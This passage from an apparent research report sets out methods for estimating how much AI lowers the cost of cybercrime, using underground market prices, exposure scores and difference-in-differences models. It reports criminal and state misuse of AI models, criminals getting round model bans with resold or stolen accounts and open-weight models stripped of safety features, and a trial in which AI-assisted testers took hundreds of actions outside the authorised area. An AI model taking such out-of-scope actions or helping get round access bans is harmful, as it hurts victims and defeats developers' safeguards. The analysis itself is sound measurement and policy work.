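If all three chances are 80 per cent, one group with the capability would stay invisible 49 per cent of the time, but five such groups would all stay invisible only 3 per cent of the time. If the chances are instead 20, 50 and 30 per cent, five groups would all stay invisible 86 per cent of the time, and it would take about 100 groups to bring this down to 5 per cent. Seeing no such groups is therefore much better evidence that a capability isn't widespread than that nobody has it, which supports the more modest version of Hughes and colleagues' conclusion.

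The formula assumes the groups decide independently. If they all have the same reason not to sell, such as a mainstream product that already does the job, the chance that at least one sells could be no higher for a thousand groups than for one.

Keeping a good method private is often more profitable than selling it. For example, if a fraudster's AI system earns $20,000 a month, selling it to 50 customers for $100 a month each would bring in only $5,000, and the customers would compete for the same victims and attract the attention of banks. A booter operator, by contrast, earns money from subscriptions and nothing from the attacks themselves. We should therefore expect AI tools that improve services for other criminals to appear on the market long before tools that are good at robbing the public.

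Proving that a product works is easy for some products and difficult for others. A booter's customer can test an attack within minutes. Someone selling an unknown software flaw has to persuade the buyer without revealing enough that the buyer no longer needs to pay, and each person who learns about the flaw makes the software's maker more likely to fix it.

| Capability | Worth selling? | Easy to prove? | Would researchers see it? | Value of silence as evidence |
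|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system that runs a booter for a beginner | Yes | Yes | Probably, since it needs many customers | High |
| General help with coding | Rarely, because AI companies already sell it | Yes | Yes | Very low |
| Very profitable fraud system | Often better to keep | Partly | Sometimes | Low |
| Unknown software flaw | Sometimes, to a few buyers | Hard | Rarely | Low |
| State espionage system | No | Not relevant | No | None |
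| Help with a biological attack | Almost never | Hard and dangerous | Very unlikely | Almost none |

### States and catastrophic crimes

Governments have little reason to offer their methods to criminals, and their agencies can do for themselves much of what criminals buy. Anthropic describes an espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents changed the malware and tested it again until it passed. Anthropic links the group to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group apparently had its own automated version of what crypter sellers offer, and this could work very well without taking any customers from those sellers.

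Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks that building such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI. The gain was in how much work the group could do, and no outsider paid for any of it.

AI use in weapons programmes also never reaches a market. According to Anthropic, one group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing rocket guidance software. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The closest thing to a price for this uplift would be the salaries of the engineers Claude replaced.

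Biological attacks are an even harder case, because they have no regular market in which a price could fall. Anthropic reports five cases of scientists using Claude for research that might help treat disease or develop a weapon. It does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, safeguards had limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest class of models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical. In another, a scientist took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for work on viruses related to smallpox, using Claude Opus 5, one of the company's stronger models.

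That scientist reached Claude through a reseller, so one part of the work, access to the model, probably had a price. But the reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Unless it charged by subject, its price would have been the same for work on dangerous viruses as for anything else, and a researcher tracking that price would have learned nothing about the use of AI in biology.

Counting attacks would not help much either. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of five years without one would fall only from 95 to 90 per cent. Five years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the risk had stayed the same. Researchers have to rely on controlled trials, tests of the models and what developers can see of their own users' work to estimate this kind of uplift.

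## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

If a crime has a market, researchers can look for a change in prices after a new model comes out. But prices also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers need to estimate what the price would have been without the model. They can do this using the price of a service that AI can't make much cheaper to produce, provided that other events affected both prices in the same way.

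### Two jumps after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for an effect of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 without such a comparison. They applied an interrupted time series, like the one for booters, to reports from two public databases, AbuseIPDB for internet addresses involved in attacks or spam and Chainabuse for cryptocurrency scams. The number of addresses reported each week jumped by 1.12 million at the time of the release, about 24 per cent above the earlier trend. Scam reports jumped by 722 a week, or about 76 per cent, and then grew faster than before.

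The timing makes it hard to believe that ChatGPT caused all of this. The model places both jumps at the release itself, before criminals had much time to work out how to use a chatbot. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks earlier, which may have prompted both scams and reports of scams. Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin and still found an effect, but that wouldn't account for people reporting more because the news had alarmed them. They mention that a comparison series could help rule out other explanations. If reports of some abuse that chatbots can't assist had also risen by 24 per cent, none of the jump in reported addresses could be attributed to ChatGPT.

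### Choosing services and scoring their exposure

The researcher should choose the services before looking at their prices. Initial access attracted attention because its average price had fallen by 69 per cent, and anyone who selects services because their prices fell will find falling prices whether or not AI had any effect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly has analysts define the attacks and estimate the risk without AI before they estimate what AI adds.

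Each service then needs an exposure score, which estimates how much of its production cost AI could save:

exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of cost × share of that cost AI can save)

The figures for this phishing kit are invented.

| Task | Share of cost | Saving with AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and translating bank pages | 50% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Web hosting | 20% | 0% | 0.00 |
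| Getting past the bank's security codes | 20% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Customer support | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Exposure score | 100% | | 0.50 |

Estimates of the savings should come from tests where possible. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long a model takes compared with people or ordinary software, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets. For tasks that nobody has tested, the researcher has to ask experts, who may disagree widely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports estimates from nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, of how AI would change one type of ransomware attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. One estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, perhaps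 because they had overlooked the starting figure. Several people should therefore score each service without seeing its price, and the researcher should check whether the result depends on whose scores are used.

A score applies to only one generation of models. An agent that can test its own code may save far more of a malware developer's time than a 2023 chatbot could, so each major release needs its own scores.

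Good comparison services are hard to find, because they should share everything with the exposed services except the exposure. These are some candidates, with rough judgements of how AI affects them:

| Service | Exposure | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing kits | High | Exposed service |
| Crypters | Medium to high | Exposed service, if the price allows for how long a file stays hidden |
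| Initial access | Medium | Exposed service, but stolen passwords also affect its price |
| Booter subscriptions | Low, because the code was already free | Comparison, outside periods of police action |
| Phone verification | Very low | Poor comparison, because AI-run accounts may raise demand |
| Drugs on the same dark-web markets | None | Comparison for market closures and currency swings, but not for better computer security |

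The researcher would then collect data, for at least a year before and after the release, on quality-adjusted prices, sales, and how many sellers enter and leave the market.

### The difference between two differences

The standard method for this kind of comparison is called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the exposed services with the change in the others over the same period. With many services and months, the model is

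log(*p*ₛₜ) = *a*ₛ + *m*ₜ + *β*(*E*ₛ × *Post*ₜ) + *e*ₛₜ

where *p*ₛₜ is the quality-adjusted price of service *s* in month *t*. The term *a*ₛ allows each service its own usual price, and *m*ₜ captures anything that changes all prices in the same proportion, such as a swing in bitcoin. *E*ₛ is the exposure score, *Post*ₜ is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, and *e*ₛₜ is whatever remains unexplained. The effect of AI is *β*, the extra change in log price for a service with an exposure of 1 compared with a service with an exposure of 0.

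In the simplest invented example, there is one service of each kind.

| | Before | After | After / before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed service (*E* = 1) | $100 | $70 | 0.70 |
| Comparison service (*E* = 0) | $50 | $45 | 0.90 |
| Exposed relative to comparison | | | 0.78 |

The price of the exposed service fell by 30 per cent, from $100 to $70, but the comparison service suggests that it would have fallen by 10 per cent anyway, to $90. The relative fall is therefore 22 per cent, since 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. In the model, *β* = log(0.70) − log(0.90) = −0.251, and e^(−0.251) = 0.78, the same ratio.

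Real services would have less extreme exposure scores. If the same prices belonged to services with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, *β* would be −0.251/0.6, or −0.419, which implies a 34 per cent fall for a fully exposed service. The 22 per cent figure is safer to report because nobody has observed a fully exposed service, so the 34 per cent figure relies on the assumption that the effect grows steadily with exposure.

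### How the comparison can go wrong

The calculation assumes that both prices would have changed in the same proportion without the new model. Suppose the exposed service had already been getting cheaper by 2 per cent a month relative to the comparison. After another twelve months, it would be 21.5 per cent cheaper relative to the comparison, almost exactly the effect attributed to AI. Such a trend is plausible, given how far wages for solving CAPTCHAs fell as recruiters found cheaper workers. The researcher can check whether the ratio of the two prices was stable before the release, although sparse data could easily hide a drift of 2 per cent a month.

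AI may also affect the comparison service. If programmers who could no longer make a living from phishing kits moved into the comparison market, their competition might explain why its price fell from $50 to $45. AI would then have caused the full 30 per cent fall in the price of the exposed service, and the comparison would understate its effect. If AI instead increases demand for the comparison service and raises its price, the comparison would overstate how much AI lowered the price of the exposed service.

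An AI model's release date may be a poor guide to when criminals started using it. Hughes and colleagues cite research on innovation showing that people usually take up a technology piecemeal and adapt it to their own work. If the effect grew evenly from nothing to 22 per cent over a year, the statistical model above would estimate only the average, about 12 per cent. Estimating a separate effect for each quarter would reveal the growth, but the longer the period after release, the more other events could explain that growth.

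Several developers may also release strong models within weeks of each other, leaving no period in which only one was new. The researcher could replace *Post* with the best score any available model had achieved on a fixed test, so that a big advance counted for more than a small one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* similarly ties its risk estimates to two cybersecurity tests. But the best score tends to rise over time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of anything else that grows, so the most informative periods are those in which the score jumped suddenly.

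Police action can coincide with an AI release by chance. The FBI seized 48 booters two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so an analyst who overlooked the seizures might attribute the later fall in attacks to ChatGPT. Comparing booters with another criminal service would not remove the problem, because the police had targeted only booters. Leaving out the weeks around each police operation would help, but there have been many. Vu and colleagues list further action against booters and related websites in April, November and December 2024, and note that police usually time their operations for Christmas, when attacks increase.

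Changes in defences can make price comparisons misleading when prices aren't fully adjusted for quality. If the price of a phishing kit fell from $100 to $70 after the release, but the share of kits that worked also fell from 90 to 63 per cent, the cost per working kit stayed at about $111.

Finally, the data may come from very few independent sellers. A seller often changes all their prices at once, so 10,000 listings from 12 sellers are closer to 12 observations than to 10,000. For example, two users posted most of the access offers on RAMP, so a decision by either one could have looked like a change in the whole market. The usual remedy is to treat each seller's listings as a single cluster when calculating the margin of error.

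### Frontier or open-weight models

Even convincing evidence that AI had affected prices would not show which models criminals had used. This matters for policy because a developer can tighten safeguards on a frontier model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already copied. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents this difference with a multiplier on the harm that AI adds. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public service and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because users can retrain the model and remove its safety features. The paper assumes these values, so even rough evidence from markets would be useful.

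To separate the two kinds of model, the researcher can give each service two exposure scores and each month two measures of access:

log(*p*ₛₜ) = *a*ₛ + *m*ₜ + *β*₁(*F*ₛ × *A*ₜ) + *β*₂(*O*ₛ × *W*ₜ) + *e*ₛₜ

*F*ₛ and *O*ₛ are the service's exposures to frontier and open-weight models. *A*ₜ measures how easily criminals can use a frontier model, so it can fall as well as rise. *W*ₜ changes from 0 to 1 when a sufficiently capable open-weight model comes out and then stays there. The competing hypotheses predict different changes in the price of exposed services relative to the others:

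| Hypothesis | After a frontier release | During a wave of bans | After a comparable open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models provide the saving | Falls | Rises again | Little change if frontier access is easy |
| Open-weight models provide the saving | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Criminals use either and switch easily | Falls | Rises only if no good open-weight model exists yet | Little change, but later bans stop mattering |
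| AI provides no saving | No change | No change | No change |

Bans help isolate the effect of AI only if they interrupt criminals' access to the models. If resold accounts cost no more during the bans and last as long as before, criminals have probably kept their access, and we could learn nothing about frontier models from steady prices for attack services.

Even a complete interruption in access to AI would not undo work that a model had already done. A phishing kit written with AI in March still works in April, so its price may not change when its author loses access. Prices should react faster for services that need AI every day. Crypters may be among them if their sellers use a model to produce each new version.

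The timing of bans is another difficulty. Developers tend to ban people when they discover a surge in misuse, so prices might change because of whatever caused the surge rather than because of the ban. An interruption in access with an unrelated cause would be better evidence. For example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for most of April 2023 because of a privacy dispute. But Italian sellers were probably too few to affect prices set by worldwide competition, and some could have disguised their location.

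The hardest problem is that criminals can switch models when they are banned from one. Suppose a frontier model lowers the price of a service from $90 to $70, and bans then raise it only to $73 because criminals move to an open-weight model that is nearly as good. The $3 increase measures the effect of the bans given that alternative, while the frontier model's effect when it first came out could have been the full $20. The researcher would have to compare bans from before and after the open-weight release, and there may not be enough of either. Rapid7 finds open-weight models, stolen accounts and hijacked API keys for sale in the same underground ecosystem, so a seller could change models without customers noticing.

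### Checking the result

A placebo test applies the same analysis to a date when nothing relevant happened. Suppose the researcher tries 24 such dates and finds a relative fall of at least 22 per cent on three of them. Falls that large are then fairly common without a new model, so the one after the real release is weak evidence that the model had an effect. The researcher can also run the test on services, by treating each unexposed service as though AI had affected it and seeing how often a large effect appears.

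This test is much stronger with several exposed services. If only one of ten services is exposed, there is a 10 per cent chance that it would have the largest price fall at random. If five are exposed, the chance that they would have the five largest falls is 1 in 252. If AI caused the falls, they should also be larger for services with higher exposure scores, which few rival explanations would predict.

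Independent data on attacks and losses could show whether cheaper services led to more crime, but the totals are very uncertain. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $500 billion, a 20 per cent rise due to AI would add $100 billion in damage, which some AI developers have treated as catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that such totals are too uncertain to reveal the effect of AI.

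This is right about the total, although a series can have the wrong level and still be useful for measuring changes. Much of the uncertainty comes from scaling up British and American surveys to the whole world, and someone who repeated a survey every year could skip that step. But the British survey obtained costs from fewer than 80 large businesses, so a single huge company could change the average. The American survey also has a problem, because it covered only six kinds of crime against individuals. These made up about 30 per cent of such crimes in FBI complaints from 2019 and only 14 per cent in 2024, so repeating the survey in 2024 would have missed most of what people were reporting.

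Lukosiute and colleagues propose tracking a representative set of crimes instead, with a panel of experts to weigh the evidence on each. Signs of AI use could include machine-written code in malware and changes in the workforce of fraud operations. Gangs in South-East Asia hold some of these workers captive, force them to run scams, and demand ransoms for their release or sell them to other gangs. Lukosiute and colleagues use the ransoms and sale prices as a rough guide to how much the gangs expect each person to earn. These prices might fall if AI could do the work instead, but they might rise if AI made each captive more productive. The reported figures vary so much that they imply total earnings of anywhere from $0.7 billion to $35 billion, so only a very large change would be visible.

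The researcher has to make test purchases before and after a model's release, using the same tests each time, and so needs to start buying before knowing which model will matter.

As another check, analysts can use controlled trials to predict roughly how much a price should fall. In the penetration test run by Yu and colleagues, one person got into the internal network for every 12 hours of work with AI and every 53 hours without it, which is 77 per cent less time. If this work made up 30 per cent of the price of initial access, and sellers passed on half of the saving, the price should fall by about 12 per cent. With half of the saving still passed on, the price would fall by 4 per cent if the work made up 10 per cent of it. If the work made up half of the price and sellers passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by 38 per cent.

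An estimated price fall of 22 per cent would therefore be consistent with the trial, while a fall of 60 per cent would suggest that something besides the saved labour was involved. The prediction is approximate because the participants were authorised testers on a network built for the study, and so few people succeeded without AI that the 53 hours could easily have been 30 or 100. The participants with AI also took 505 actions against targets outside the authorised area, compared with eight by those without it. In a real intrusion, such activity might alert the victim and cancel some of the benefit. Yu and colleagues chose a DeepSeek model partly because safety refusals rarely interrupted the work, so the saving might be smaller with a model that refused more often.

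### From a price effect to the cost per victim

A 22 per cent fall in the price of one input has a much smaller effect on the cost of a campaign. If the input makes up a share *w* of the campaign's cost, its price falls by *d*, and the number of victims rises by *g*, then

new cost per victim / old cost per victim = (1 − *wd*) / (1 + *g*)

All three quantities are uncertain, so the result should be a range. This invented example starts from a cost of $500 per victim and uses a margin of error of 10 to 33 per cent for the price effect.

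| | Low effect | Middle | High effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the input's price (*d*) | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| Input's share of campaign cost (*w*) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Increase in victims (*g*) | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| New cost per victim | $495 | $435 | $360 |
| Fall in cost per victim | 1% | 13% | 28% |

Better price data would narrow the range in the first row only. In the high case, the cost would be about $450 without the extra victims, instead of $360, so nearly two-thirds of the saving comes from the extra victims, whose number we can't estimate from prices.

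The table applies to criminals who buy the input. Those who make it themselves gain more if sellers keep part of what they save. In the earlier example, AI lowered the price by $20. If sellers passed on only half of their savings, AI lowered the cost of production by $40, and a criminal who makes the input would save the full $40.

Estimates of *g* could come from trials or records of real attacks. The closest existing figures are in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which divides the chance of success with AI by the chance without it. If this ratio were 1.25 and the group made the same number of attempts, it would have 25 per cent more victims. The report models nine kinds of attack, including denial of service and the sale of initial access, and finds that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven, with the largest increase in phishing.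 It presents the numbers as illustrations. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine, and a language model playing five different experts supplied the rest. In the one case that both assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase in losses could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

These figures are therefore too weak to confirm a market study's findings, but such a study could test predictions based on them. If AI helps phishing most, prices of services for phishers should be among the most affected, unless the benefit goes to people who write their own messages.

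To estimate total harm, a researcher would also need to know how many more attacks people launch when attacks get cheaper. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the loss from each successful attack. If the cost per victim fell from $500 to $435, criminals might attack twice as often, or hardly more often than before if they were already short of bank accounts to receive the money.

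### Effects too small to detect

Prices for criminal services vary so much that a study may need hundreds of sellers to detect a modest change. The table below gives the number of independent sellers needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level. It assumes that the prices of similar products typically differ by a factor of about two (a standard deviation of 0.8 in log price), and that a single seller's price changes by about 30 per cent between the two periods for reasons unrelated to AI (a standard deviation of 0.3).

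| True relative fall | Different sellers before and after | Same sellers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 320 in each of four groups | 23 in each of two groups |
| 10% | 1,810 in each of four groups | 128 in each of two groups |
| 5% | 7,630 in each of four groups | 537 in each of two groups |

The four groups are the exposed and comparison sellers in each period. Following the same sellers across both periods requires a much smaller sample, but it only works for sellers who stay in business, and it leaves out newcomers, who may be the ones using AI to undercut everybody else. The crypter study collected 491 threads in more than five years, and Rapid7's second access report had 53 threads from Exploit, so neither could supply the larger samples needed when the sellers differ between periods.

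More sellers would not solve the problem if the study covered only two services. Suppose the price of each service drifts by about 15 per cent a year for reasons specific to that service, such as a police raid or a new defence. With one exposed service and one comparison service, the study could reliably detect only a relative fall of about 45 per cent or more, even with unlimited data on sellers. Detecting the invented 22 per cent effect would require at least six services of each kind, and detecting a 10 per cent effect would require at least 32 of each. These numbers are slightly optimistic because the standard formula is less accurate with so few services.

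Detecting the fall of about 12 per cent predicted from the penetration-testing trial would require 24 services of each kind. The 2018 study of eight dark-web markets divided what criminal businesses could buy there into only ten categories. AI could therefore cut the work of breaking into a network by three-quarters, and such a study would probably not detect a change in price.
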